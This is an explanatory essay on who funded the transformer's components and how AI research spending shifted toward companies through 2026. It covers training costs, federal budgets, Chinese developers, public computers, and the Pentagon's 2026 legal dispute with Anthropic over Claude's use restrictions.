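The decoder has an extra attention step, which takes its queries from the translation so far and its keys and values from the encoder. During training the program has the whole correct translation, so it hides the later words by setting their scores to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero. This lets it train on predicting every word of the translation in parallel.

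### Encoder-decoder models and attention

*Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder-Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation* (Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues, 2014) used one network to compress a phrase into 1,000 numbers and another to turn those numbers into a phrase in a second language. The pair improved an existing statistical translation system. Three months later, *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (Sutskever, Vinyals and Le, 2014) translated whole sentences with long short-term memory networks. It credited Nal Kalchbrenner and Phil Blunsom with building, in 2013, the first network to turn a sentence into a list of numbers and back.

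Cho and four co-authors thanked NSERC, CIFAR, the Canada Research Chairs program and two Canadian computing services. Two other co-authors were partly funded by the European Commission and BOLT, a DARPA program. Sutskever, Vinyals and Le worked at Google and named no funder.

Both designs had to encode a sentence of any length as a fixed-length list of numbers, which made long sentences hard to translate. Sutskever and his colleagues partly solved this by feeding in each sentence backward. This raised their BLEU score from 25.9 to 30.6, although they could not fully explain why.

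*Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) used attention to solve the problem. The program kept a separate list of numbers for each word of the original sentence. Each time it chose a word of the translation, it scored all the lists, turned the scores into weights and took a weighted average of the lists. When it translated "European Economic Area" as "zone économique européenne", it matched "zone" to "Area", then "économique" to "Economic" and "européenne" to "European".

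Attention raised the BLEU score of networks trained on sentences of up to 50 words from 17.82 to 26.75. Longer training raised it to 28.45, still well below the 33.30 of Moses, a standard statistical system. But on sentences containing only common words, the network with longer training scored slightly higher than Moses, 36.15 to 35.63.

Bahdanau was at Jacobs University in Bremen, and Cho and Bengio were at the University of Montreal. They thanked the same five Canadian sources as in the earlier paper, and Bahdanau also thanked the company Planet Intelligent Systems. They used a text collection from the 2014 WMT translation test, and more than half of its 850 million words came from the European Parliament and the United Nations. Google later trained the transformer on text from the same test.

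### Residual connections and layer normalization

Adding layers to a network often made it less accurate, even though the extra layers could in principle learn to pass their input along unchanged. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), Kaiming He, Xiangyu Zhang and two colleagues, all at Microsoft, trained an 18-layer network that misclassified 27.9 percent of ImageNet pictures and a 34-layer one that misclassified 28.5 percent. They fixed this by adding the input of each small group of layers to its output, so that a group that computes F(x) from its input x passes on F(x) + x. A group with nothing useful to contribute can then learn to make F(x) zero. With these residual connections, the 34-layer network's error fell to 25.0 percent.

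The transformer has a residual connection around each of its 30 steps, 12 in the encoder and 18 in the decoder. Highway networks, which appeared at about the same time as residual connections, used gates to control how much of the input passed through. Kaiming He and his colleagues pointed out that highway networks had shown no gains in accuracy at depths of more than 100 layers. The transformer was much shallower, so highway connections might have been good enough for it.

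Layer normalization keeps the numbers in a network from becoming too large or too small. For each word, it takes the list of numbers that represents the word, subtracts the list's average from each number and divides by the list's standard deviation, so 2, 4 and 6 become −1.22, 0 and 1.22. The network then rescales and shifts the results by learned amounts. *Layer Normalization* (Ba, Kiros and Hinton, 2016) reports a test in which a network for matching pictures with captions reached its best result in 60 percent of the time it took without the method.

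Google researchers had published an older method, batch normalization, in 2015. It takes averages across many training examples, which *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) says can be unreliable when the examples differ in length. Layer normalization therefore suited sentences better.

Ba, Kiros and Hinton, who introduced layer normalization, worked at the University of Toronto, and Hinton also worked at Google. They credited grants from NSERC, the Canada Foundation for Innovation and Google. Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen (2023), in *Who is leading in AI*, list layer normalization as a Google innovation, along with the transformer. They were comparing companies, so they had no reason to count universities, but anyone using their list to work out who paid for language models would miss two Canadian public funders.

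### Dropout, label smoothing and Adam

Dropout, which randomly switches off a network's units, also came from Toronto, where Hinton's group had used it in AlexNet. Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues gave the fullest account of it in *Dropout* (2014). *Dropout* acknowledges only public funding, from NSERC, an Ontario graduate scholarship and an Early Researcher Award. In its 2012 paper on the method, the group had also thanked Google and Microsoft.

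*Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues, 2015) introduced label smoothing for image recognition. A network normally learns to assign a probability of 1 to the right answer and 0 to everything else. The transformer used label smoothing to train toward about 0.9 for the right word, with the remaining 0.1 spread over the whole vocabulary. This makes the network less overconfident. Four of the paper's five authors worked at Google and one at University College London.

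Vaswani and colleagues measured what some of these parts contributed. Their standard model scored 25.8 BLEU on a development set, compared with 24.6 without dropout, 25.3 without label smoothing and 24.9 with one attention head instead of eight. Dropout and label smoothing helped, but the transformer would have worked without either. They reported no version without residual connections, layer normalization or Adam.

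Adam sets how far each weight moves during training. Basic gradient descent uses the same step size for every weight. Adam keeps a running average, m, of each weight's slope (∂E/∂w) and another, v, of the slope's square, then subtracts α·m/√v from the weight, where α is the step size. If one weight's slope stays at 0.01 and another's stays at 10, m/√v is 1 for both, so they move at the same pace. If a slope keeps changing sign, its average stays near zero and the weight hardly moves.

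Diederik Kingma of the University of Amsterdam and Jimmy Ba of Toronto designed Adam (2014) to combine the advantages of two earlier methods, AdaGrad and RMSProp. Hinton and a colleague had presented RMSProp in a free online course. Adam matched or beat it in Kingma and Ba's tests, so RMSProp was a fairly close substitute available to the transformer's developers. Bahdanau and colleagues had used another method, Adadelta.

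Kingma and Ba wrote that their paper "would probably not have existed without the support of Google Deepmind". A Google fellowship also supported Kingma's doctorate. Public support included some computing on a Dutch national system, backed by the SURF foundation.

### Byte-pair encoding

Early neural translators could handle only a limited vocabulary. Bahdanau and colleagues kept the 30,000 most common words in each language and replaced the rest with an "unknown" marker. This was a serious problem for German, which forms long compounds freely. One set of German training text contained 1.75 million different words.

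Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, handled rare words by adapting byte-pair encoding, a data compression method. The program starts with single characters and repeatedly joins the most common neighboring pair. For example, "t" and "h" might become "th", and later "th" and "e" might become "the". After tens of thousands of joins, common words are whole and rare ones are in pieces. One of their systems correctly translated "health research institutes" into German by assembling "Gesundheits", "forsch", "ungsinstitu" and "ten", although a linguist would have divided the word elsewhere.

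"Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units" adapted byte-pair encoding to split rare words into smaller pieces for translation. Its three researchers, at the University of Edinburgh, had a grant from the European Union's Horizon 2020 program and worked with Samsung's research institute in Poland. Their results suggest that another method could have replaced byte-pair encoding. Splitting rare words into pairs of characters gave a best score of 25.3 BLEU for English to German, against 24.7 for byte-pair encoding. Google's transformer team used byte-pair encoding only for German. For French they used "word pieces", a similar method from Google's existing translation system.

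### The funders of each part

The table lists the authors' employers and the funders they named. For residual connections and label smoothing, we assume that the companies paid for their employees' work.

| Part | Authors' employers | Funding |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder-decoder, 2014 | University of Montreal; Jacobs University; Université du Maine, France | NSERC, CIFAR, Canada Research Chairs, Compute Canada, Calcul Québec; European Commission; DARPA |
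| Encoder-decoder, 2014 | Google | Statement missing; Google as employer |
| Attention, 2014 | Jacobs University; University of Montreal | NSERC, CIFAR, Canada Research Chairs, Compute Canada, Calcul Québec; Planet Intelligent Systems |
| Dropout, 2014 | University of Toronto | NSERC; Ontario scholarship; Early Researcher Award |
| Adam, 2014 | University of Amsterdam; University of Toronto | Google, including DeepMind; SURF |
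| Byte-pair encoding, 2015 | University of Edinburgh | European Union; cooperation with Samsung |
| Residual connections, 2015 | Microsoft | Microsoft as employer |
| Label smoothing, 2015 | Google; University College London | Google as employer |
| Layer normalization, 2016 | University of Toronto; Google | NSERC, Canada Foundation for Innovation, Google |
| Transformer, 2017 | Google | Statement missing; Google as employer |

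The transformer paper lists its co-author Aidan Gomez at the University of Toronto, with a footnote that he did the work at Google Brain. The Adam paper also lists OpenAI as an affiliation for Kingma, but the table leaves it out because OpenAI was founded in 2015, after the paper first appeared.

### The cost of the machines and the people

Google trained each transformer on one machine with eight Nvidia P100 graphics chips. The standard model took 12 hours and the larger one 3.5 days, or 96 and 672 chip-hours. "Attention Is All You Need" gives no prices. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the standard model would have cost about $190 and the larger one about $1,340.

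The research took many more runs than that. The paper reports results for both model sizes on two language pairs, plus 18 variations on the standard model. If each variation took as long to train as the standard model, the published results required 3,264 chip-hours, or about $6,500.

Google almost certainly spent much more on the authors' pay than on computing. If each author cost $200,000 a year and spent six months on the project, the total would be $800,000, about 120 times the cost of the published runs. Both figures are assumptions, but the ratio would still be about 30 to 1 if computing cost twice as much and the authors were paid half as much. One author alone tested "countless model variants", so the unpublished experiments could narrow the gap, but closing it would have taken an enormous amount of computing.

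A well-equipped university could therefore have afforded the final training runs. Bahdanau and colleagues trained their best attention model for 252 hours on a single chip, which was more chip-hours than the standard transformer needed, though on older hardware. Sutskever, Vinyals and Le used about 1,900 chip-hours.

Few universities could have matched the team that developed the transformer. Jakob Uszkoreit proposed replacing recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time, with attention. Ashish Vaswani and Illia Polosukhin built the first transformer models, and Noam Shazeer proposed scaled dot-product attention and multi-head attention. Others spent long periods testing variants and rewriting the software. At the assumed rate, the eight researchers would have cost $1.6 million a year, more than CIFAR spent each year on its whole neural network program.

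### Three ways to count

| What is counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Employers of the transformer's authors | Google, for all eight |
| Funders of the eight parts | Public bodies helped with six; companies helped with at least six |
| Funders of the part that was hardest to replace | Mostly Canadian public bodies |

Most of the transformer's parts had both public and company support, although the transformer looks entirely private when counted by employer. The *Dropout* paper names only public funders, while residual connections and label smoothing seem to have depended on company money. How to classify byte-pair encoding depends on whether Samsung's cooperation included funding.

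Canadian agencies helped fund four of the eight parts. The US government helped fund only one, through DARPA, which partly supported two researchers at a French university. American public money contributed more to the earlier work, such as the 1986 backpropagation paper and the BLEU score.

The third count requires judging which parts could have been replaced. Google's team could have left out dropout and label smoothing with a modest loss of accuracy, and Adam and byte-pair encoding both had close substitutes. Highway networks might have replaced residual connections. Layer normalization would have been harder to replace, and Google shares the credit for it with two Canadian agencies. Encoder-decoder models were essential to the 2017 design, but two separately funded groups published them within three months of each other, so neither group's funders were indispensable.

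The remaining part is attention, which the transformer needed. By 2015 it was already very important to translation. In *Multi-task Sequence to Sequence Learning*, Luong, Le and colleagues (2015) wrote that recent work had found it "crucial" to encoder-decoder models. But someone else might have invented it without Canadian grants. Alex Graves had used a similar method to generate handwriting in 2013, although his version could only move forward through the text, which would not work for translating between languages with different word orders.

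### Whether the parts or the combination mattered more

Google's defenders can argue that the combination was the real advance. Any laboratory could have read the papers on the individual parts, but Google's team put them together and removed the recurrent network that nearly all earlier attention systems had kept. Removing it let the transformer process all the words of a sentence at once, but a table of the transformer's parts would not show that decision. The larger transformer scored 28.4 BLEU on English-to-German translation. The best earlier result, 26.36, came from a combination of several networks that had taken more than three times as much computation to train.

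The other serious attempts to avoid recurrent networks in translation also came from companies. DeepMind had built ByteNet and Facebook had built ConvS2S, both using convolutional networks. This supports the view that companies were leading by 2017. It also suggests that, without Google, a rival might have found something similar to the transformer within a few years.

But company researchers weren't generally better at combining ideas. Liang and colleagues measured how unusually AI papers combined the earlier work they cited, and in 2020 the median for university teams was 2.8 times that for company teams. Company teams did better on influence. Their papers from 2015 were 74 percent more likely than university papers to be among the most cited. The transformer was both influential and an unusual combination, so it doesn't fit either pattern neatly.

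Defenders of public funding can reply that the parts had to exist first. Uszkoreit's proposal made sense only because attention already worked, and mainly public money had paid for the research showing that it worked. This argument is strong for attention but weak for the parts that Google could have replaced or left out. Google deserves most of the credit for the 2017 design, but the history of attention rules out the claim that the transformer was almost exclusively private.

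The Montreal researchers had published their attention method openly, so Google could use it without asking NSERC or CIFAR, and Canada's grants gave the country no control over what Google built. Neither funder could have known in 2014 that setting a condition on the use of attention would matter later.

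## 2017 to 2026: company spending overtakes public spending

A well-equipped university could have paid for the computing behind the 2017 transformer. By 2024 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, was spending more on computing for research than the US government spent on all AI research. Federal spending had grown since the 1980s, but company spending had grown far faster.

### Models, benchmarks and doctorates

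Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson measured the shift in a 2023 article in *Science*. Their main finding was that companies now build nearly all of the largest AI models, according to *Study*, Eastwood's summary from MIT's business school. Several of their other measures also shifted toward companies.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Companies' share of the largest models | 11% in 2010 | 96% in 2021 |
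| New AI doctorates going to industry | 21% in 2004 | Almost 70% in 2020 |
| Time that companies, alone or with universities, held the lead on 20 benchmarks | 62% before 2017 | 91% since 2020 |
| Papers at leading conferences with a company co-author | 22% in 2000 | 38% in 2020 |

Companies already led most benchmarks before the transformer, so they did not take over suddenly in 2017. Their share rose least in conference papers, probably because researchers can still write good papers without much computing power. The first row measures who could afford a large model and is weak evidence of who paid for the ideas in it. For example, a 2021 Google language model counts as a company model even though it uses attention, which was funded mostly by public money.

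Companies built 87 of the 95 notable AI models that Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts for 2025, the latest full year. Universities built one, companies and universities built five together, and other organizations built two. The counts come from a database kept by the research group Epoch AI, which covers more than 3,700 AI models. Our World in Data's *Affiliation of research teams building notable AI systems, by year of publication* uses a later copy of the database, from November 26, 2026, in which the entries for 2026 are still incomplete.

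Epoch's definitions favor companies somewhat, though no reasonable change to them would close a gap of 87 to one. A model can qualify as notable by having more than a million monthly users or costing more than $1 million to train, which few university models do. A model counts as a collaboration only if at least 30 percent of its authors come from companies and at least 30 percent from universities, so a company paper with two university authors out of ten counts as industry. Tsinghua University in Beijing, for instance, contributed to four of the notable models of 2025.

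The share of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada who took jobs in industry peaked at 77 percent in 2022, according to Wally Boston's *AI in Academia*, and fell to 63 percent in 2024. According to Stanford HAI, companies hired 288 in 2024, about as many as the 280 they hired in 2022, while universities hired 145, up from 79.

### What conference papers acknowledge

By contrast, AI papers acknowledged public or nonprofit funding much more often than company funding. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity* (Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues, 2025) examined 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Between 2018 and 2022, 51 percent of papers acknowledged public or nonprofit funding, 10 percent acknowledged company funding and 39 percent named no funder. The share acknowledging company funding rose from 0.6 percent in 1998 to 4 percent in 2016 and 11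 percent in 2020, then fell to 9 percent in 2022. The most frequently acknowledged funders were a European Union research program, a British research council and the German Research Foundation, which had also supported long short-term memory.

Gnewuch and colleagues took their data from Scopus, a database that gets funders' names mainly from acknowledgements. This method misses most in-house funding, because company researchers seldom acknowledge their salaries. Under the study's rules, a company paper with no funding statement would be classed as "non-funded", alongside papers by academics who had no grant. Google's transformer paper would have been in that group too, but Google presented it at NeurIPS, which Scopus did not include, and the researchers used another conference instead.

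The undercount could be large. Ahmed and colleagues found a company co-author on 38 percent of papers from 2020, but in the other study only 11 percent acknowledged company money. The two studies covered different conferences, and one co-author at a company doesn't mean the company paid for the whole paper, so the true share probably lies between the two figures. The non-funded group also seems to contain a lot besides company work. Its median paper had 10 citations, compared with 86 for papers that acknowledged company money and 44 for those with only public or nonprofit funders, and papers from the leading company laboratories would probably have had more than 10.

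The decline after 2020 may mean that companies were publishing less at conferences, as Gnewuch and colleagues suggest. OpenAI, for example, didn't publish its GPT-4 report at one. Companies also now share less of their work. In 2025 the developers of 80 of the 95 notable models kept their training code private, according to Stanford HAI. Their study is therefore good evidence that governments still pay for much of the research that anyone can read, but it can't show who pays for AI research as a whole.

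### Why training became so expensive

Training a language model takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. Doubling both the model's size and the amount of text therefore takes four times as much computing. Developers kept increasing both because larger models performed better in a fairly predictable way. Investors could estimate what their money would buy, which had seldom been true of AI research.

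Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use a simple formula to turn operations into dollars:

cost = operations ÷ (chip's top speed × share of that speed achieved × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Training a model with 140 billion weights on 12 trillion tokens takes about 10²⁵ operations. A chip running at a quarter of its top speed of 989 trillion operations a second would need 11.2 million hours, which would cost about $22 million at $2 an hour. Google's larger 2017 transformer took 672 chip-hours to train, on much slower chips.

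Cottier, Rahman and colleagues estimated in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) that the final training run cost $40 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and $30 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. These figures include energy and wear on the hardware, but not salaries. Among models that ranked in the top ten for computing used when they were released, the cost had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, a rate that compounds to about a thousandfold in eight years.

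The increase has since slowed a little. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch's database to track the most expensive training run up to July 2026, and finds that the cost has grown roughly tenfold since GPT-4. That implies a cost of about $400 million, doubling every year.

Even $400 million is a small part of what a leading model costs to develop. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data, basic research and unreleased models. A government or university that could afford only the final run would still lack most of the research behind it.

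### Federal research and company spending

US agencies other than the Defense Department allocated $1.5 billion to AI in 2021. Ahmed and colleagues compared this with the $1.5 billion that Google spent on DeepMind in 2019. The years don't match and the comparison leaves out military research, but it suggests that by about 2020 a single company laboratory cost as much as all civilian federal spending on AI.

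Newer figures from NITRD (2026), the federal program that coordinates computing research, allow a better test. They cover AI spending by both civilian and military agencies, and separate programs mainly about AI from AI work within other programs, such as robotics research. The table compares the total of these two categories with the capital spending of the largest cloud companies, taken from Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*.

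| Year | Federal AI research | Cloud companies' capital spending | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $3.9 billion | $241 billion | 62 to 1 |
| 2025 | $4.2 billion (estimate) | $416 billion | 99 to 1 |
| 2026 | $2.8 billion (proposed) | $777 billion (partly forecast) | 275 to 1 |

The last row is the least certain. Congress can approve more than the president proposes, and NITRD notes that agencies often spend more than they requested. Other estimates of capital spending in 2026 are lower. The Next Web (2026) gives a July Wall Street consensus of about $730 billion, and FactSet (2026) expected more than $690 billion.

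All three ratios exaggerate the gap in research. Capital spending pays for buildings, chips and power equipment, which the cloud companies also use to serve customers and run services unrelated to AI. The gap is much smaller when only research spending is compared. Even so, OpenAI spent $5 billion on research computing in 2024, excluding salaries, which was more than the $3.9 billion that all federal agencies spent on AI research. Its final training runs that year cost the equivalent of about 13 percent of the federal total. The $400 million run implied by Poleg's figures would have equaled nearly half of the $890 million that the NSF was expected to spend on AI research in 2025.

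Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the initial cost of a one-gigawatt AI data center at $38 billion, which equals about nine years of federal AI research spending at the 2025 level.

Federal AI spending was $274 million in 1988, or about $730 million in 2024 prices. By 2024 it had grown more than fivefold after inflation, if the definitions are comparable. The Defense Department, including DARPA, paid for 59 percent of basic AI research and 95 percent of applied AI research in 1988, but supplied only about 21 percent of federal AI spending in 2024. The largest funder in 2024 was the National Institutes of Health, with $1.3 billion. More than three-quarters of that was for AI work inside programs with another main purpose, such as managing medical data, so very little of the NIH money could have gone toward building a competitor to ChatGPT.

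### From donations to investors and lenders

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit with $1 billion in pledges from donors, and promised to be "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". By 2019 its leaders had decided that donations would not pay for the computing they wanted. They set up a company that could take investors' money but capped their returns, and Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. Even if the donors had paid them in full, the original pledges would have covered only about ten weeks of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. Epoch AI says OpenAI has committed to spend roughly $50 billion on computing in 2026, which is about the total of those pledges every week.

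Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has increased its spending even faster, from a smaller base. It spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI. These figures include the cost of running models for customers, whose payments now help finance the next models.

The leading developers earn far less than the data centers they are planning will cost. In *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), Epoch AI doubts that they could raise all the money alone, but thinks a lack of finance is unlikely to stop their growth soon. Cloud companies initially pay much of the cost, because they build the data centers and rent them out.

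Until recently the cloud companies could pay for their capital spending out of their own earnings. But capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle has been growing by about 70 percent a year, while cash from their operations has been growing by about 23 percent, according to an Epoch analysis reported by The Decoder. On those trends, capital spending would exceed operating cash in about the third quarter of 2026. Amazon's operations brought in $148.5 billion in the year to March 2026, but only $1.2 billion remained after capital spending, down from about $26 billion a year earlier. Alphabet, Google's parent company, raised $85 billion by selling shares, and other companies have turned to bonds and leases.

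The five companies will probably need more outside money. Their capital spending is expected to rise by about $534 billion between 2025 and 2027, according to Reuters figures reported by The Next Web.

All five were still profitable, and all but Oracle had large cash reserves. But relying on lenders could make private funding more fragile, because today's developers could lose funding if bond investors changed their minds, even if the research was going well. When IBM lost interest in AI around 1960, it was because its own managers had changed their minds.

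### China's developers and their funders

China produced 30 of the notable models of 2025, compared with 50 from the United States. Alibaba, an online retail and cloud company that funds its own research, built 11 of the Chinese models, one fewer than Google's total. DeepSeek, whose R1 model briefly matched the best American models in February 2025, grew out of a hedge fund that paid for its early work.

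Chinese developers have much less money than their American competitors. The six leading Chinese developers earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI, according to Epoch AI. MiniMax and Z.ai, two start-ups that listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, had to publish their accounts. Denain and Wu found that MiniMax spent $141 million on research computing in a year and Z.ai spent $216 million. Final training runs made up about 23 percent of that spending at MiniMax and 12 percent at Z.ai, compared with 10 percent at OpenAI.

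A company that is behind should be able to skip some experiments because it can see what worked for the leaders. MiniMax's higher percentage fits this idea, but Z.ai's hardly does, and Denain and Wu think three companies are too few to settle the question. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models. If that is true, Anthropic's investors unintentionally paid for some of the work behind a Chinese competitor's models.

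The Chinese state also invests directly in AI companies. According to Stanford figures reported by Quartz, private investment in AI was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. But Chinese government guidance funds, which use public money to buy stakes in companies, have put an estimated $184 billion into AI firms since 2000. That averages about $7 billion a year, well above US federal spending on AI research in 2025, although the US money went mostly to research and the Chinese money to company shares. Epoch counts Chinese models as company models, which hides some of the public money behind them.

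## Grants, public computers and contracts as levers in 2026

In the 1960s ARPA's computing office, IPTO, paid for most American AI research but seldom used the power this gave it. By 2026 the Pentagon was a minor customer of the leading AI developers, yet it tried to dictate terms to one of them. Governments now fund AI mainly through research grants, public computers, purchases and shares in companies.

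### Research grants

The NSF expected to spend about $890 million on AI research in 2025. The agency says its awards that year included $100 million for its AI Research Institutes, which study subjects such as drug development, new materials and how people work with AI. By comparison, Anthropic spent more than $100 million a day on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

The White House asked Congress to cut the NSF's total budget from about $9 billion to $3.9 billion for fiscal 2026, but Congress approved about $8.75 billion. The agency had already canceled well over a thousand grants in 2025. Restoring the budget does not fully repair this damage, because researchers who lost a grant halfway through have less reason to plan their work around another.

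Communications of the ACM's *Federal Funding Academic Research* (2025) includes articles by three winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Martin Hellman, who won it for work on public key cryptography, accepts that some changes to federal funding are "probably needed" but argues that the current cuts will harm the economy and national security. David Patterson estimates that his five government-funded projects led to sales worth about 10,000 times the grants. That figure is weak evidence about the average grant, because his career was unusually successful and the companies that sold the products also had to invest in them. Jack Dongarra worries about the upkeep of scientific software, such as the mathematical libraries that make supercomputers useful.

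Dongarra's example is a good guide to what companies underfund. Shared software helps a company's competitors as much as the company itself, so each has a reason to let someone else pay. The NSF and other agencies funded the early work on LLVM, a set of tools for turning programs into instructions that chips can follow. Many systems now rely on it, including Nvidia's CUDA. Companies also have a reason to let others pay for training students, because a graduate can take a job with a rival.

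*Keeping the Dream Alive* argues more broadly that much private research refines existing ideas and leaves universities to discover new ones. The transformer is an obvious exception. Companies may also have less reason to study problems outside their main markets, such as farming, for which the Department of Agriculture has funded five AI institutes since 2020.

Grants can change which subjects researchers study and how many people learn to do research. They give a government almost no power over AI developers, which can hire the graduates and read the papers without accepting public money. The NSF could attach conditions to its grants, but these would bind only the universities that received the money, not the companies that later used the results.

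### Public computers

The National AI Research Resource is the main American program for giving academics computing power. The NSF has run it as a pilot since 2024, and more than 600 research teams have joined. Companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft donated some of the computing. The Energy Department's Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025, is meant to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and data so that AI can speed up scientific discovery. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed agreements to take part.

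Britain and the European Union have also built public computers for AI. One rough measure of their size is how long each would need for one leading training run. The most expensive run up to July 2026 probably cost about $400 million, which would buy 200 million chip-hours at $2 an hour. The table uses chip counts that the operators announced in 2025. It assumes that one project has the whole computer and that all the chips are equally fast.

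| Public computer | AI chips | Time for 200 million chip-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI, Bristol | 5,448 | 4.2 years |
| JUPITER, Jülich, Germany | About 24,000 | 11 months |
| Solstice, Argonne National Laboratory, Illinois (planned) | 100,000 | 12 weeks |

Solstice should do better than this because its chips are newer. Its capacity is still modest compared with that of Anthropic, a leading developer, which agreed in October 2025 to use up to a million of Google's AI chips and also has other suppliers. Developers also need far more computing for experiments and other research than for the final training run.

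The British government said in 2025 that it would increase its public AI computing twentyfold by 2030, and the European Commission proposed "gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each. Even if these facilities are finished on time, hundreds of research groups will have to share them.

These computers are much better suited to testing new ideas. The published experiments in Google's 2017 transformer paper took about 3,264 chip-hours, which Isambard-AI could supply in 36 minutes. A university group with an idea as good as attention could test it on a public computer. But public computing has not yet changed who builds the leading models, nearly all of which still come from companies. These companies have their own data centers, so they can ignore any conditions a government sets for using its machines. Governments also buy most of their AI chips from Nvidia, as the companies do.

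### What the Pentagon buys

In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. It had no duty to spend the full amounts.

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex* reports that the Pentagon earmarked more than $5.8 billion in the last fiscal year for work by nine AI companies, and that the ceilings on their contracts were "much higher". Some of the nine were counted only because they owned a large stake in a company with a recent AI award, so the total probably includes cloud services and other work that has little to do with advanced models. The total was about 0.6 percent of a defense budget of nearly $1 trillion.

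The Pentagon can set the terms when it buys missiles and aircraft carriers because it is their only American buyer, but it has no such power in software. Lauren Dailey, who bought technology for its Silicon Valley office, said in 2021 that the department was "not even an important minority buyer" in the software market. She helped popularize contracts called "other transactions", which avoid most of the usual purchasing rules and leave nearly everything open to negotiation, including who owns the data. The Pentagon made about 1,700 such awards in 2019 and had 7,400 agreements worth $18 billion in 2024.

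This speed has drawbacks. Frank Kendall, who ran Pentagon purchasing under President Obama, encouraged some use of these contracts but warned that a badly written one makes it hard to hold the supplier to account. The Pentagon's inspector general found in 2021 and 2022 that the department didn't know how many of these contracts it had.

A developer can avoid the Pentagon's terms by letting its contract end, as Google did in 2018 after thousands of employees protested against Project Maven, a program that used AI to analyze military video. The military still got the technology from other suppliers, including Palantir and Amazon, and Maven is now a permanent program.

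Military sales have changed some products and policies since then. Anthropic built special versions of its Claude models for national security agencies and loosened its rules for them. Google dropped its ban on using its AI for weapons in 2025, although the Bulletin doesn't show that Pentagon contracts were the reason. In spring 2026 Google, OpenAI, Nvidia, SpaceX and others agreed to make their technology available on classified networks, but they have published few details of the terms.

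### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon, which the administration now calls the Department of War, seemed satisfied with Claude until early 2026. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes a good working relationship. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and Anthropic had received a Top Secret clearance after an 18-month review. Anthropic's rules let military users analyze foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations with Claude, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", in which weapons kill without human control.

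In fall 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that Congress had written surveillance law before AI changed what a government could learn about its citizens.

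Pentagon officials did not want a supplier to be able to veto lawful operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, said Anthropic had told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception. If that is accurate, his objection is understandable, because commanders could hardly wait for a company's permission during an attack. But the Pentagon didn't have to accept Amodei's terms, since he repeatedly offered to help it switch to another supplier.

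On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he said, he would label the company a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. He was threatening to treat Claude either as a danger to national security or as essential.

Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defense. Anthropic received formal notice of the label on March 4. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about their draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

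Anthropic had to bring two cases because Hegseth had issued two labels, each under a different law, as Parloff explained on the legal website Lawfare.

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| March 9 | Anthropic files cases in California and Washington |
| March 26 | The California judge suspends the first label and the wider bans |
| April 8 | The Washington appeals court refuses to suspend the second label |
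| August 27 | The California judge rules for Anthropic |
| September 25 | The Washington appeals court upholds the second label, 2–1 |
| October 13 | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |

### Why the two courts disagreed

The law in the California case covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage a national security system. Judge Rita Lin found that Anthropic did not fit this description. The government's whole case for the label was a four-page memo by Michael, which said that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. By the time of the ruling, the government had largely abandoned the claim that Anthropic could access a model already running on military systems. It also conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are hard to inspect.

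Lin concluded that officials had violated the First Amendment by acting mainly to punish Anthropic for criticizing them in public. She also ruled that the law did not let Hegseth stop contractors from doing unrelated business with the company. She left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

The Washington case depended on a broader law from 2018. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the opinion at length, reports that the majority read this law as covering anyone who might manipulate a product so that it fails to work. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". He said that Anthropic's speech about AI safety was protected, but that the company was banned for refusing a contract term, not for that speech.

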